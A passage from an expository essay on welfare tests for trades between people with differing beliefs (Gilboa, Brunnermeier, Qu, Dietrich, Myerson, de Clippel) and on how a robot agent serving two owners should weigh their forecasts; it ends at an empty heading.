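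A deal between people with different beliefs can still pass the test. Agnes has an idea for a company that needs an investment of 1 million dollars and will be worth 10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She thinks success is 90 per cent likely but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks it is 30 per cent likely and puts up the million for half the profit. He gains 4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses 1 million if it fails, so on average he benefits at any probability of success above about 18 per cent, while Agnes benefits at any probability above zero. Many shared beliefs would therefore lead both to accept the deal, which moves the risk from Agnes, who doesn't want it, to Barry, who is willing to take it.

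A trade that fails the test also exposes the parties to exploitation. Gilboa and colleagues proved that when the outcomes are sums of money, an outsider who knows the parties' utilities and sees such a trade can design a bet that at least some of them would accept even if they held no risky assets. The outsider could charge a fee and make a certain profit. People who only trade away risks they already bear don't reveal a disagreement about probabilities that an outsider could exploit in this way.

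### Requiring agreement under several beliefs

Gayer and colleagues' stricter unanimity test requires that everyone gain according to each party's actual belief. They illustrate it with Ada, another founder, who would have to work 16 hours a day for three years. Her investor, Babbage, offers the same terms as Barry and shares his forecast of 30 per cent. Both gain at Ada's forecast of 90 per cent, so the deal passes the no-betting test. But Babbage thinks Ada is making a mistake and would advise his own daughter against the deal, so it fails the unanimity test.

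Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, consider a planner who is sure that some people's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, but doesn't know which belief is right. The planner treats every weighted average of the parties' beliefs as reasonable. Their criterion has two versions:

- For a given set of welfare weights, *f* is belief-neutral superior to *g* if the expected weighted total of utilities is at least as high from *f* under every reasonable belief, and higher under at least one.
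- Without fixed weights, an arrangement is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some feasible alternative is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The alternative may differ from belief to belief. If no reasonable belief allows such an alternative, the arrangement is belief-neutral efficient.

Their example is a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Each is 90 per cent sure of being right. The loser will pay the winner 100 dollars, and the winner will pay 50 dollars to replace the pillow, which they have to cut open to settle the bet. Each therefore expects to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 dollars. But together they lose 50 dollars whoever is right, so with equal weights on the two men, the bet is worse than no bet under any belief about the filling.

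The planner can thus rank "no bet" above a bet that both people want. Under the no-betting test, the bet does not count as an improvement, but "no bet" does not rank above it either.

The oil trade leaves Ann and Bob's total money unchanged, so if they are indifferent to risk, it is neither better nor worse than no trade by the belief-neutral criterion with equal weights. Suppose instead that each person's utility is the square root of their money. Each would then stake 60 cents, leaving the winner with $1.60 and the loser with $0.40. Each would expect a utility of about 1.05, up from 1 without the trade. But their utilities would add up to about 1.90 whatever the price of oil, down from 2, so the trade would be worse under every belief.

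### One pillow, several verdicts

A third kind of test restricts the belief that may justify a deal. Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, keeps both no-betting conditions but requires that whenever the parties assign an event the same probability, p₀ does too.

His example is another pillow, with two bettors here called Kay and Leo. Both think the pillow has a 0.1 probability of being a limited edition filled with goose down. Kay gives polyester a probability of 0.8 and ordinary feathers 0.1, and Leo does the reverse. If the pillow is a limited edition, they will resell it for 150 dollars and split the proceeds and the 90 dollar price, gaining 30 dollars each. Otherwise they will cut it open, and whoever is wrong about the filling will pay the full 90 dollars plus 10 dollars to the other. Each expects to gain 0.1 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 1 dollar.

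The verdicts depend on the resale price.

| Resale price | Both expect to gain | No-betting test | Qu's test | Belief-neutral, equal weights | Unanimity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 dollars | Yes | Passes | Fails | Bet is worse | Fails |
| 1,000 dollars | Yes | Passes | Passes | Bet is better | Fails |
| 2,000 dollars | Yes | Passes | Passes | Bet is better | Passes |

At 150 dollars, the bet passes the no-betting test because both would expect to gain if, for example, they both assigned probabilities of 0.7 to goose down, 0.2 to feathers and 0.1 to polyester. But both think goose down has a probability of only 0.1, which gives them a combined expected loss of 75 dollars, however they split the remaining 0.9 between feathers and polyester.

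At 1,000 dollars, the average total becomes a gain of 10 dollars. If Kay and Leo thought polyester and feathers equally likely, each would gain 5 dollars. But by Kay's actual belief, Leo would lose 33.50 dollars, so the bet still fails the unanimity test.

Qu's test and the belief-neutral criterion agree here because Kay and Leo's expected total depends only on the probability of goose down, which they agree about. The two tests give different results for Ada's deal. Suppose she values her three years of hard work at 3 million dollars. At a success probability of 0.9, she expects to gain about 1 million and Babbage about 4 million. She and Babbage share no relevant belief, so the deal passes Qu's test. But at 0.3 their combined expected loss is 1 million, so the belief-neutral criterion ranks neither option higher. In such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene.

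### Beliefs that fit the evidence

Gilboa and colleagues allow any shared belief p₀ because, if one party may be wrong, all of them may be. They admit that this makes the test sensitive to how one lists the states. A failing bet could pass if someone added a state that everyone considers impossible and in which the bet brings "eternal bliss" to all, because a shared belief could give that state enough weight to justify the bet. Qu's test prevents this because the parties agree that the state has a probability of zero.

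Qu respects agreed probabilities because the case for intervening rests on conflicting beliefs, and here the beliefs don't conflict. Agreement is weaker grounds than evidence, because Kay and Leo could both be wrong about goose down. Brunnermeier and colleagues count beliefs as reasonable only if they fit any overall statistics that everyone accepts. For example, motorists may know the average accident rate while each expects the accidents to happen to others. A planner who uses that average can judge a seat-belt law without knowing which drivers are mistaken.

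Li (2022) suggests in *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion* that reasonable beliefs could also be those that don't contradict hard evidence, such as scenarios from government experts. Under Li's test, *f* is better than *g* if, under at least one reasonable belief, *g* gives everyone less than *f* would give them under any reasonable belief.

However, a belief can fit all the evidence a person has and still be badly wrong. Čopič (2014), in *Disagreement, Information, and Welfare*, describes two people who can either trade or keep to themselves. Without trade, each sees only a steady income, so each can go on believing that trade would turn out badly for her without ever seeing evidence against it. Both prefer not to trade, although under the true probabilities both would gain from it. The no-betting test detects this mistake because trade gives the two a larger total in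 every state, so no single belief could make both of them better off without it. A justifying belief should therefore fit the evidence and be one that all the parties could share.

### The cake and the treatment rule

The cake deal has already failed the no-betting test against an even split, which is worth 20 to each owner. With a shared probability *q* of red, the deal is worth 30q to Alice and 30(1 − q) to her co-owner, and no *q* puts both above 20. The deal therefore also fails Qu's test and the unanimity test.

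The deal also does badly by the belief-neutral criterion, because its expected total is 30 under every belief, against 40 for the even split. It is inefficient whatever the welfare weights. At *q* = 0.9, for example, it is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to her co-owner, while a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of giving her the whole cake and a 30 per cent chance of an even split would be worth 27 and 6. The even split also ranks above the deal by Li's test if *q* = 0.5 is a reasonable belief, since the deal is then worth only 15 to each owner, compared with 20 from the even split.

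These verdicts compare the deal with an even split. If the owners would otherwise get nothing, the deal is better for both whenever *q* is strictly between 0 and 1, so it passes. But an even split would also be better for both than nothing, so they don't need the bet to cooperate.

Iris and Joel's binding rule does better than interim bargaining whichever treatment is right. Both doctors therefore gain from it under every possible belief, and it passes all of these tests.

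The doctors' shared goal explains part of this result. An agreement gives both of them the same gain in any given state. If each expects to gain under his or her own prior, the expected gain is positive under both priors and under any average of the two. So any agreement that both prefer in advance passes the unanimity test and is better under every belief that Brunnermeier and colleagues call reasonable. When there are more than two theories about the treatments, a binding rule might still do harm under some belief that is not an average of the doctors' priors.

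The cake's owners have opposed goals and use the sensor reading only to choose a winner. A bargain between people with different beliefs is therefore easiest to justify when it improves how they use evidence, and hardest to justify when it only moves a prize from one to another. Agnes and Barry's deal is in between because it divides money between people with separate interests, but also funds a company and places the risk where it does least harm.

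### The case for honouring bets

In *Challenges to A Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) asks why society should stop two consenting adults from betting if they harm nobody else. He says he is not a fan of gambling, but he finds the Pareto principle more persuasive than any axiom that would forbid such a bet. He also doubts that a regulator can identify the correct belief, and asks whether rules should curb trades by people with contrarian expectations, such as an investor who thinks a market is in a bubble.

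Duffie sees both beliefs and utilities as matters of personal taste. They can also be impossible to tell apart in practice. In his mathematical example, an investor with an unusual forecast makes the same trades as one with an ordinary forecast who needs to hedge an existing risk. A ban on bets could therefore block useful insurance.

Gayer and colleagues reply that utilities remain meaningful after the uncertainty is resolved. Once the price of oil is known, Ann still wants money, but her old forecast no longer matters. The no-betting test also doesn't rely on a privileged belief, since any belief may justify a trade.

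A more technical defence comes from Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*. They propose three conditions for a consistent regulator:

- Allow any trade that all parties want if they have the same beliefs.
- If several unrelated trades of this kind are acceptable separately, allow them together.
- If a combination of two unrelated trades is acceptable, allow each of them alone.

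Only a regulator who allows every voluntary trade can satisfy all three. The oil example shows why once we add two cautious people. Cai has 2 dollars if oil is expensive and 10 cents if it is cheap, and shares Ann's forecast. Djal has the reverse, and shares Bob's forecast. Cai gives Ann a dollar if oil is expensive and receives one if it is cheap, which insures Cai and gives Ann the position she wants. Djal and Bob make the opposite trade. The first two conditions require the regulator to allow both trades together. But all four people end up with what they would have if Ann had bet with Bob, and Cai and Djal had insured each other. The third condition therefore requires the regulator to allow Ann and Bob's bet on its own.

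The no-betting test violates the second condition. Each pair's trade passes the test on its own, but the two trades together fail because there is no single belief under which both Ann and Bob are better off. A regulator could instead reject the third condition, arguing that Ann's position was useful only because it insured Cai. That requires knowing who trades with whom, but on an anonymous exchange, as Duffie points out, algorithms may split each order among many counterparties.

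Brunnermeier and colleagues answer the argument that both bettors consented by looking at how each expects the other to fare. Stiglitz expects to gain 35 dollars from the pillow bet and expects Wilson to lose 85. Brunnermeier and colleagues call this a kind of externality, although one of the three disagrees with using the word so broadly. They also accept that speculation can do good, for example by giving traders a reason to gather information that helps others hedge.

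The argument from consent is weakest when the bettors use other people's money. Gilboa and colleagues would find it troubling if two pension funds made a trade that failed their test, because savers could lose their retirement income. They imagine a regulator who asks the funds to identify a single belief under which both gain, using levels of caution set by the regulator. But they present this as a first step and are wary of recommending policy.

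In two experiments, Grossmann (2024, *Knowledge and Freedom*) let participants acting as policymakers intervene in a decision-maker's choice, and varied how much the decision-maker knew about it. The rate of intervention fell by more than 60 per cent when the decision-maker had full knowledge. This suggests that people respect informed choices, but each choice belonged to one person, so the experiments don't show how people would treat a bet between two informed people who disagree.

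### Choosing a voting rule

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) applies similar reasoning to groups that choose a voting rule before they know what they will vote on. Suppose some members want to approve a proposal and others want to reject it, and each side thinks that more than two thirds of the group shares its view. Both sides will support a two-thirds majority rule because both expect to win.

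Nakada and colleagues measure how well a rule serves a member by the probability that the group's decision matches that member's preference. They compare each rule with its inverse, which always produces the opposite decision. If every member's probability of a match is below one half, everyone would do better under the inverse. They call a rule robust if, under every belief in a given set, at least one member's probability of a match is above one half. When the set contains every average of the members' beliefs, robustness is the same as belief-neutral efficiency when the only options are the rule and its inverse.

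In a group of nine, the two-thirds rule requires six votes. Suppose exactly five members will favour a proposal, and everyone is equally likely to be among them. The proposal fails, and each member has only a 4/9 chance of getting the result they prefer. Under simple majority rule, the chance is 5/9. The two-thirds rule is therefore not robust if the set of beliefs includes this belief.

If the set includes every possible belief, the robust rules are exactly the weighted majority rules that never produce a tie. With an odd number of members, simple majority is the only robust rule that treats everyone alike. With an even number, no robust rule does. A casting vote, as in the United States Senate, makes majority rule robust but gives one person a special role. Keeping the status quo after a tie, as in the British House of Commons, treats members alike but guarantees only that somebody's chance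 is at least one half.

Nakada and colleagues also show that if each member judges the rule by his or her own belief, only dictatorship gives somebody a better than even chance of getting his or her way, whatever the members believe. Under any other rule, every member could be certain that the group would overrule him or her.

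## Principals who disagree because they know different things

People can disagree because each has seen something the other hasn't, though the tests of social efficiency treat conflicting beliefs as a sign that somebody is mistaken. Both people may be reasoning well, and each would change their mind on hearing what the other knows. A disagreement that comes from different priors remains even after everyone has shared all their evidence.

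### Aumann's theorem

Mia and Noel sit on a board that must decide whether to license a drug. Both start with a probability of 0.5 that it works. Each then sees the result of a separate trial, and each result is four times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. Each member's odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so each now has a probability of 0.8 that the drug works.

If Mia tells Noel her new figure, he can work out that she has seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. He multiplies his own odds by 4, and she does the same when she hears his figure. Both reach odds of 16:1, a probability of about 0.94.

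Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have different information. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Two people can have equal posteriors without using all the information they have between them. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, Mia sees one and Noel sees the other, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each assigns probability 0.5 to a match whatever their own coin shows, so announcing these probabilities reveals nothing. If they told each other what they saw, they would know the answer.

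The theorem implies that if the principals' beliefs are common knowledge and still differ, then either their priors differ or somebody doesn't update by Bayes' rule. The cake's owners and the two doctors are in this position. If the principals share a prior, an agent shouldn't base bets on their different beliefs, because the difference would disappear once each knew what the other believed. Critch calls his assumption of common knowledge critical because people who bargain should be expected to learn from each other's behaviour.

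### Pooling beliefs that rest on different evidence

The linear and geometric pools of 0.8 and 0.8 are both 0.8, but Mia and Noel's combined evidence supports 16/17, or about 0.94. The error can change the decision. Suppose licensing the drug gains 1 if it works and loses 9 if it doesn't. At 0.8, the expected value of licensing is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so Mia and Noel would both veto it if they bargained without sharing their evidence. At 16/17, the expected value is about 0.41.

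Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, derived a rule for such cases. It multiplies the members' posteriors for each hypothesis and divides by the shared prior once for every member after the first:

π(H) ∝ π₁(H) × … × πₙ(H) / p(H)ⁿ⁻¹.

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. Each posterior includes the prior, so multiplying *n* posteriors counts the prior *n* times, and the division removes the extra copies. For Mia and Noel, the rule gives 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28 for "works" and 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.08 for "doesn't work", again a ratio of 16:1.

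The members report only probabilities, which helps when their evidence is too complicated to describe. But the group has to accept each member's interpretation of their own evidence. The pieces of evidence must also be independent given each hypothesis. The two coins fail this condition, and the rule leaves the probability of a match at 0.5.

Two people who agree on 0.8 can have very different evidence, depending on where they started.

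| Shared prior | Likelihood ratio of each person's evidence | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

In the last row, both people have seen evidence against the hypothesis, and their combined evidence is stronger than either of them realises. A group that automatically adopts any belief its members share, as Hylland and Zeckhauser required, would therefore go wrong in every row but the third.

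If the priors differ too, Dietrich first pools the priors and then multiplies the result by the ratio of each member's posterior to his or her own prior. He argues that equal weights are easier to justify for priors than for posteriors, since everybody's prior rests on the same information. When only Ann hears the forecast of rain, the geometric pool of her and Ben's current beliefs gives odds of only 2:1. Dietrich's rule pools their priors to 1:1 and multiplies by Ann's likelihood ratio of 4, which gives 4:1, the same as if both had heard the forecast. Dietrich proved that his rule matches the result of sharing the information exactly when the pool for the priors gives the same answer whether members update before or after pooling, as the geometric pool does.

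### When some members share evidence

In a group of three or more, several members but not all may know the same piece of evidence, and the rule then counts it more than once. In Dietrich's example, all three jurors have read the charge. Juror 1 has also heard the first witness and noticed the defendant's nervousness. Juror 2 has heard the second witness and noticed the defendant's smiles. Juror 3 has heard both witnesses and chatted with the defendant.

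Suppose the odds of guilt given only the charge are 1:1, each witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 3, and each juror's private observation has a ratio of 2. One juror hears the first witness, another hears the second, and the third hears both, so their odds are 6:1, 6:1 and 18:1. Multiplying these gives 648:1, but the evidence supports only 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72, or 72:1, because the multiplication counts each witness's report twice.

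The jurors could avoid this by telling everyone what the witnesses said. Dietrich's alternative is to combine beliefs in stages, each time dividing by the belief that rests on what the two sides have in common:

1. Jurors 1 and 3 agree on odds of 3:1 from the first witness, and jurors 2 and 3 agree on 3:1 from the second. Together these give 9:1.
2. Jurors 1 and 2 share only the charge, so their beliefs combine to 6 × 6 = 36.
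3. Juror 3 shares both witnesses' reports with them, so the final odds are 36 × 18 / 9 = 72.

The method works for any pattern of overlap, but every subgroup with evidence in common must meet, identify that evidence and agree on what it implies. In a large group, sharing the evidence may be less work.

### Why bargainers misreport

Mia and Noel have no reason to lie, since both want a licence only if the drug works, but principals with opposed interests often have a reason to. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, considers a seller who values an object at 0 or 80 dollars and a buyer who values it at 20 or 100. Each knows only his or her own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. Myerson calls the seller "weak" at 0 and "strong" at 80, and the buyer "weak" at 100 and "strong" at 20, because a weak trader would accept more prices.

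Suppose a mediator asks a buyer and a seller for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. An honest weak seller receives 10 from a strong buyer and 50 from a weak one, an average of 30. He does better by falsely claiming a value of 80, which loses him the sale to a strong buyer but gets him 90 from a weak one, an average of 45.

A plan is incentive compatible if each person does best by being honest and following the plan when everyone else does. In Myerson's best symmetric plan of this kind, two weak traders always deal at 50, but a weak and a strong trader deal only five times out of six, at 20 or 80, whichever price the strong trader can just accept. A weak trader expects 33.33 whether honest or lying. To keep traders honest, the plan makes them miss, one time in twelve, a deal that would benefit both. The traders must also report separately, because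 a weak seller who knew that the buyer was weak would expect 5/6 × 80 = 66.67 from lying, against 50 from honesty.

No other bargaining procedure can avoid this loss. By the revelation principle, which several economists discovered independently in the 1970s, an incentive-compatible plan can reproduce any equilibrium of any procedure. The mediator collects honest reports, works out what each person would have said under the original procedure, including any lies, and carries out the result. Nobody gains by lying to the mediator, because the mediator already makes whatever false claims would have served that person best.

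Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, found a similar loss when people divide several goods and nobody can check their reports. The private information may concern tastes or facts, such as the prospects of finding oil. In their example, one of two people either is passionate about both food and sports equipment, especially the equipment, or mildly prefers food. The ideal division would give him almost everything if he is passionate and little if he is not, so he would always claim to be passionate. To keep him honest, the plan must make that claim less rewarding, usually by assigning a mix of goods that both people would later want to change. If they expect to renegotiate, he again gains by lying. The plan therefore needs a binding commitment, as Iris and Joel's treatment rule did.

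### Efficiency when each side has a secret

A principal's type is one possible version of what he or she privately knows. A contract is interim efficient if no other contract gives every type of every principal at least as much expected utility, given that type's information, and gives some type more. If nobody can verify the principals' reports, only incentive-compatible contracts count as alternatives.

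Timing matters here as it did for the doctors. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, notes that people who agree on a procedure before learning their private information may be able to reach the best outcome that incentives allow. If they learn it first, they may face further restrictions. An offer can then reveal the type of the person making it. For example, a seller who proposes a low price is probably weak, so the buyer can hold out for a lower one.

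Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, extended the Nash solution to these bargains with three axioms. The probability-invariance axiom generalises Nash's condition on units by requiring that only the products of probabilities and utilities matter. The extension axiom adapts independence of irrelevant alternatives. The random-dictatorship axiom, which replaces symmetry, applies when each principal would have a clearly best contract to impose as dictator. If tossing a coin between those two contracts is efficient, the toss must be a solution.

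Myerson's solution is both fair and efficient when measured in "virtual utility". Myerson (1982) explains in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* that this measure exaggerates how much a type differs from the types tempted to imitate it. Weak sellers are tempted to pose as strong ones, so a strong seller's virtual value is above his real value of 80. In the honest plan it is 100, the same as a weak buyer's value. Trade between them then creates no virtual gain, so the plan can leave whether they trade to chance.

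### Contracts that wait for the facts

Principals don't need to reward each other for honesty if their private information becomes public before they carry out the contract. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) studies a laptop maker and a chip supplier who must divide a future profit. Each knows whether its own hardware will be old or new, and thinks the other's is equally likely to be either. Both facts will be public when production starts, so the contract can depend on them. The maker is indifferent to risk, while the supplier's utility is the square root of its money.

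The last three columns show what the supplier gets under each contract, and the maker keeps the rest. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Components | Chip | Profit | Nash solution in each state | Harsanyi–Selten | Myerson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Old | New | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| New | Old | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| New | New | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Applying the Nash solution separately in each state exposes the supplier to needless risk. With an old chip, it gets 4 or 3, depending on the maker's components. Myerson's contract replaces this gamble with a guaranteed 3.5, and the gamble between 4 and 5 with a guaranteed 4.5. The maker still expects 8 whichever components it has. The state-by-state contract is therefore interim inefficient, although no change could benefit both sides once the state was known.

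Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1972 solution maximises the product of the types' expected utilities, each raised to the power of that type's probability. It is also interim efficient, but it pays the supplier the same for a new chip as for an old one.

To check whether a contract is a Myerson solution, we find weights for the types under which the contract is efficient. These weights set a rate of exchange between the two sides' utilities in each state. We then imagine that the sides can transfer utility at that rate, and give each side half the total. The contract passes if every type expects as much from it as from these halves. For a maker with old components, the halves are 7.75 if the chip is old and 8.25 if it is new, which average 8. The contract gives this maker 8.5 and 7.5, which also average 8.

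### A game that leads to Myerson's solution

De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen then asked what contract the two sides would reach by themselves. In the first stage of their game, each side proposes a contract for all four states. In the second, each sees both proposals and privately decides whether to give way or insist. If both give way, a fair coin toss selects a proposal. If only one insists, its proposal takes effect with probability δ, and otherwise the talks fail. If both insist, the talks fail.

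Contracts that cover every state make it harder to punish an offer by drawing a bad conclusion from it. If δ is 0.95, a side that insists on its own proposal gets at most 95 per cent of that proposal's value, while a side that gives way can get the average value of the two proposals. A side therefore does better to give way if it values the other's proposal at more than 90 per cent of its own in every state, whatever it thinks the other side knows.

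De Clippel and colleagues studied equilibria in which both sides always give way, and let δ approach 1. At least one sequence of these equilibria always approaches an interim-efficient contract. If the feasible sets are smooth and satisfy a mild condition at their edges, every interim-efficient limit is a Myerson solution, which rules out the Harsanyi–Selten contract here. But other equilibria approach inefficient contracts, including the state-by-state Nash contract.

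A restriction on beliefs removes the inefficient limits. Suppose both sides expect the state-by-state contract, but the supplier proposes Myerson's contract with a little extra for the maker. A maker with old components gains from the proposal if the chip is old and loses if it is new, so it will insist on the state-by-state contract only if it takes the proposal as a sign of a new chip. A maker with new components gains if the chip is new and loses if it is old, so it will insist only if it takes the same proposal as a sign of an old chip.

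The proposal can reveal only what the supplier knows, so both types of maker should draw the same conclusion from it. At least one of them will then give way, which makes the proposal profitable for some type of supplier. De Clippel and colleagues proved that, under this restriction, every limit is interim efficient if each side has two types. With more types, they need a slightly stronger condition on the feasible sets. Their proof that such equilibria exist covers only two types on each side and requires further conditions. The published version, de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2022), has the same main findings about efficiency.

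The results also cover principals with different priors, because a difference in probabilities can be rewritten in the model as a difference in utilities. They don't cover private opinions about a public event. If Ann and Ben each had a secret weather forecast, everyone would eventually see the weather, but nobody could check what either of them had believed. For information that stays private, Pęski (2024) studied bargaining over a single good with money payments, where a randomly chosen side may propose a whole procedure for reaching a settlement. When each side has two possible types, the expected payoffs are the same in every equilibrium.

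### How private knowledge can shrink the gains from trade

The cake's owners could gain from a deal because their beliefs differed, but in other cases different beliefs leave less to gain. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) examines the idea that people might help distant strangers with different goals, even if they can never communicate, because their own choice to help would be evidence that similar strangers will help too.

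In Treutlein's example, each of many players has one of two goals but can divide their resources between both. The benefit to a goal is proportional to the square root of the resources a player spends on it. All players share a prior under which the two goals are equally common, but each treats their own goal as evidence about the others' goals. The table shows the Nash solution when the disagreement point is everyone pursuing only their own goal. The last column uses logarithms instead of square roots and assumes each player has a billion units of resources.

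| Probability that another player has the other goal | Resources spent on the other goal | Gain from trade | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9% |

Treutlein calls the rapid fall with square-root returns a "double decrease", an effect Stuart Armstrong had noticed earlier. When players think the other goal is rarer, they expect help from fewer people, and the Nash solution also has each of those people give less. With logarithmic returns, the first few units spent on a goal do so much good that trade remains worthwhile even when players think the other goal is rarer.

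The cake deal favors each owner in the case that he or she thinks likely. Here, each player thinks that others probably share his or her goal, which is when conceding hurts that player most, and that the people who would give something in return are rare. Treutlein assumes a common prior throughout and warns that without one, the gains might shrink further or the analysis might fail.

### Trading control for information

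Critch's robot has no procedure for owners who could still learn from each other. One problem Critch left open is how Alice could efficiently trade some of her starting weight for what Bob has observed.

He mentions an approach in which each owner states his or her posterior as a function of the other's. The next step is to look for a stable pair, in which each posterior is the right response to the other. Fixed-point theorems can guarantee that such a pair exists if the functions are continuous, but there may be several.

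For example, suppose Alice and Bob each stay at 0.5 if the other's probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. Each moves to 0.8 if the other is at 0.8 or higher and to 0.2 if the other is at 0.2 or lower, with a gradual change between these ranges. Then it is stable for both to be at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. At 0.8, each is confident because the other is, even if neither has any evidence, and the same is true at 0.2. The robot might take opposite actions in these two cases, and stability alone gives the owners no reason to prefer either. They could instead report the priors and posteriors they held before they talked and use Dietrich's rule. But if Bob can trade his information for a share of control, he has a reason to exaggerate how much he knows.

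## An agent that knows more than its principals

The robot that divided the cake had no forecast of its own, so it could only use its owners'. But many agents know more than the people they serve. A fund manager, for example, usually knows more about markets than the savers do. What such an agent should do depends on when it learns the extra fact and whether it can prove it.

- It may learn the fact after the principals have signed, from observations that their models allow for.
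- It may know the fact before they sign and be able to show them the evidence.
- It may know the fact before they sign but have only its word to offer.

### When every principal is wrong

Suppose Alice and Bob again share a new cake every day. Alice gives red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, but red in fact appears on 60 per cent of days. Ten typical readings contain six reds and four greens. Each red multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 9 and each green divides it by 9, so her relative weight grows by a factor of 9⁶/9⁴ = 81.

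The general formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a forecast *p* fits the true frequencies *q*:

D(q‖p) = q(s₁) ln[q(s₁)/p(s₁)] + … + q(sₖ) ln[q(sₖ)/p(sₖ)].

The divergence is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other. A reading *s* adds ln[p_A(s)/p_B(s)] to the logarithm of Alice's relative weight. To find the average addition, we weight each possible reading by its true frequency. The result is

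D(q‖p_B) − D(q‖p_A).

Alice's divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31, and Bob's is 0.75. The difference is 0.44, so her weight relative to Bob's grows by a geometric average factor of e^0.44 = 1.55 per reading. The tenth power of this factor is again 81.

| True frequency of red | Alice's divergence | Bob's divergence | Average factor per reading | Alice's relative weight after ten typical readings |
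|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 81 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 1.03 | 2.41 | 6,561 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.76 | 5.80 | 43 million |

Luck can delay this. If the true frequency is 0.6, Bob is still ahead after ten readings about 17 per cent of the time. But in the long run Alice gets almost all the weight, even though her forecast is also far from the truth.

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) derives the same formula for investors who divide their money among the possible states in proportion to their beliefs. The ratio of two investors' wealth then changes exactly as the ratio of the owners' weights does. The market price of a claim that pays 1 if a state occurs is the average of the investors' probabilities for that state, weighted by their wealth. If Alice and Bob were the only investors and started equally rich, a claim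 on red would cost 0.50 at first and 0.89 after ten typical readings, although the true frequency of red is 0.6.

The robot behaves like a Bayesian who considers only two hypotheses, that Alice is right and that Bob is right. As Easley and colleagues explain, a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all wrong settles on the one with the smallest divergence from the truth. A robot that has recorded 600 reds in 1,000 readings must therefore keep serving Alice according to her own forecast. Suppose the robot can order icing a day ahead. Alice would value it at 5 on a red cake and −10 on a green one, and Bob doesn't care about icing. By Alice's forecast the icing is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5, so the robot orders it. At the true frequency of 0.6, she loses 1 on average.

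The owners could have avoided this by being less certain. Suppose each had kept 1 per cent of their prior for the true hypothesis, that red appears 60 per cent of the time. This hypothesis would typically become as probable as Alice's original one after about 15 readings and as Bob's after about 6. Their forecasts would then converge and the weights would settle. Because both gave the true hypothesis the same prior probability, their relative weight would return to its original value. If Alice had given it 2 per cent and Bob 1 per cent, her relative weight would settle at twice its original value.

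The weights also adjust slowly if the frequency changes. After 100 typical readings at 60 per cent red, Alice's relative weight has grown by a factor of 9²⁰, more than a billion billion. If green then becomes the more common colour, at 60 per cent, it takes about another 100 readings to restore Bob's original relative weight. Easley and colleagues propose a modified Bayesian update for such cases that keeps the weight of any hypothesis from becoming too small. The robot could use a similar rule, but the result would generally not be efficient by the owners' priors, since both were sure that the frequency would never change.

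### Telling the owners before they sign

Critch and Russell note that their theorem requires the principals to have a persistent disagreement that the agent cannot mediate. A robot with proof of the true frequency could mediate this disagreement. Suppose the robot has a log in which 60 per cent of past readings are red. Suppose also that the owners are about to sign the deal for a single cake, and that neither gets anything if they fail to agree.

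| Arrangement | Probability of red | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour decides | Each owner's own | 27 | 27 |
| Colour decides | 0.6 | 18 | 12 |
| Even split | Any | 20 | 20 |

If the robot shows them the log and both accept the figure, they have nothing left to bet on, and the Nash solution is an even split. By the robot's forecast, disclosure raises Alice's expected utility from 18 to 20 and Bob's from 12 to 20.

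But if the robot asked the owners' permission to reveal the log, both would refuse. Whatever frequency the log recorded, they would end up with an even split, because the split gives them a total of 40 and the bet a total of only 30. Each would expect disclosure to replace a deal worth 27 with one worth 20.

The robot can also show Alice and Bob the log after they sign, as long as the cake's colour is still unknown. Alice then values the bet at 18 and Bob values it at 12, so both would agree to replace it with an even split. But if the log showed red 70 per cent of the time, the bet would be worth 21 to Alice, and she would refuse the split. Once the sensor has shown the colour, the winner will always refuse to change the deal.

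### The Hirshleifer effect

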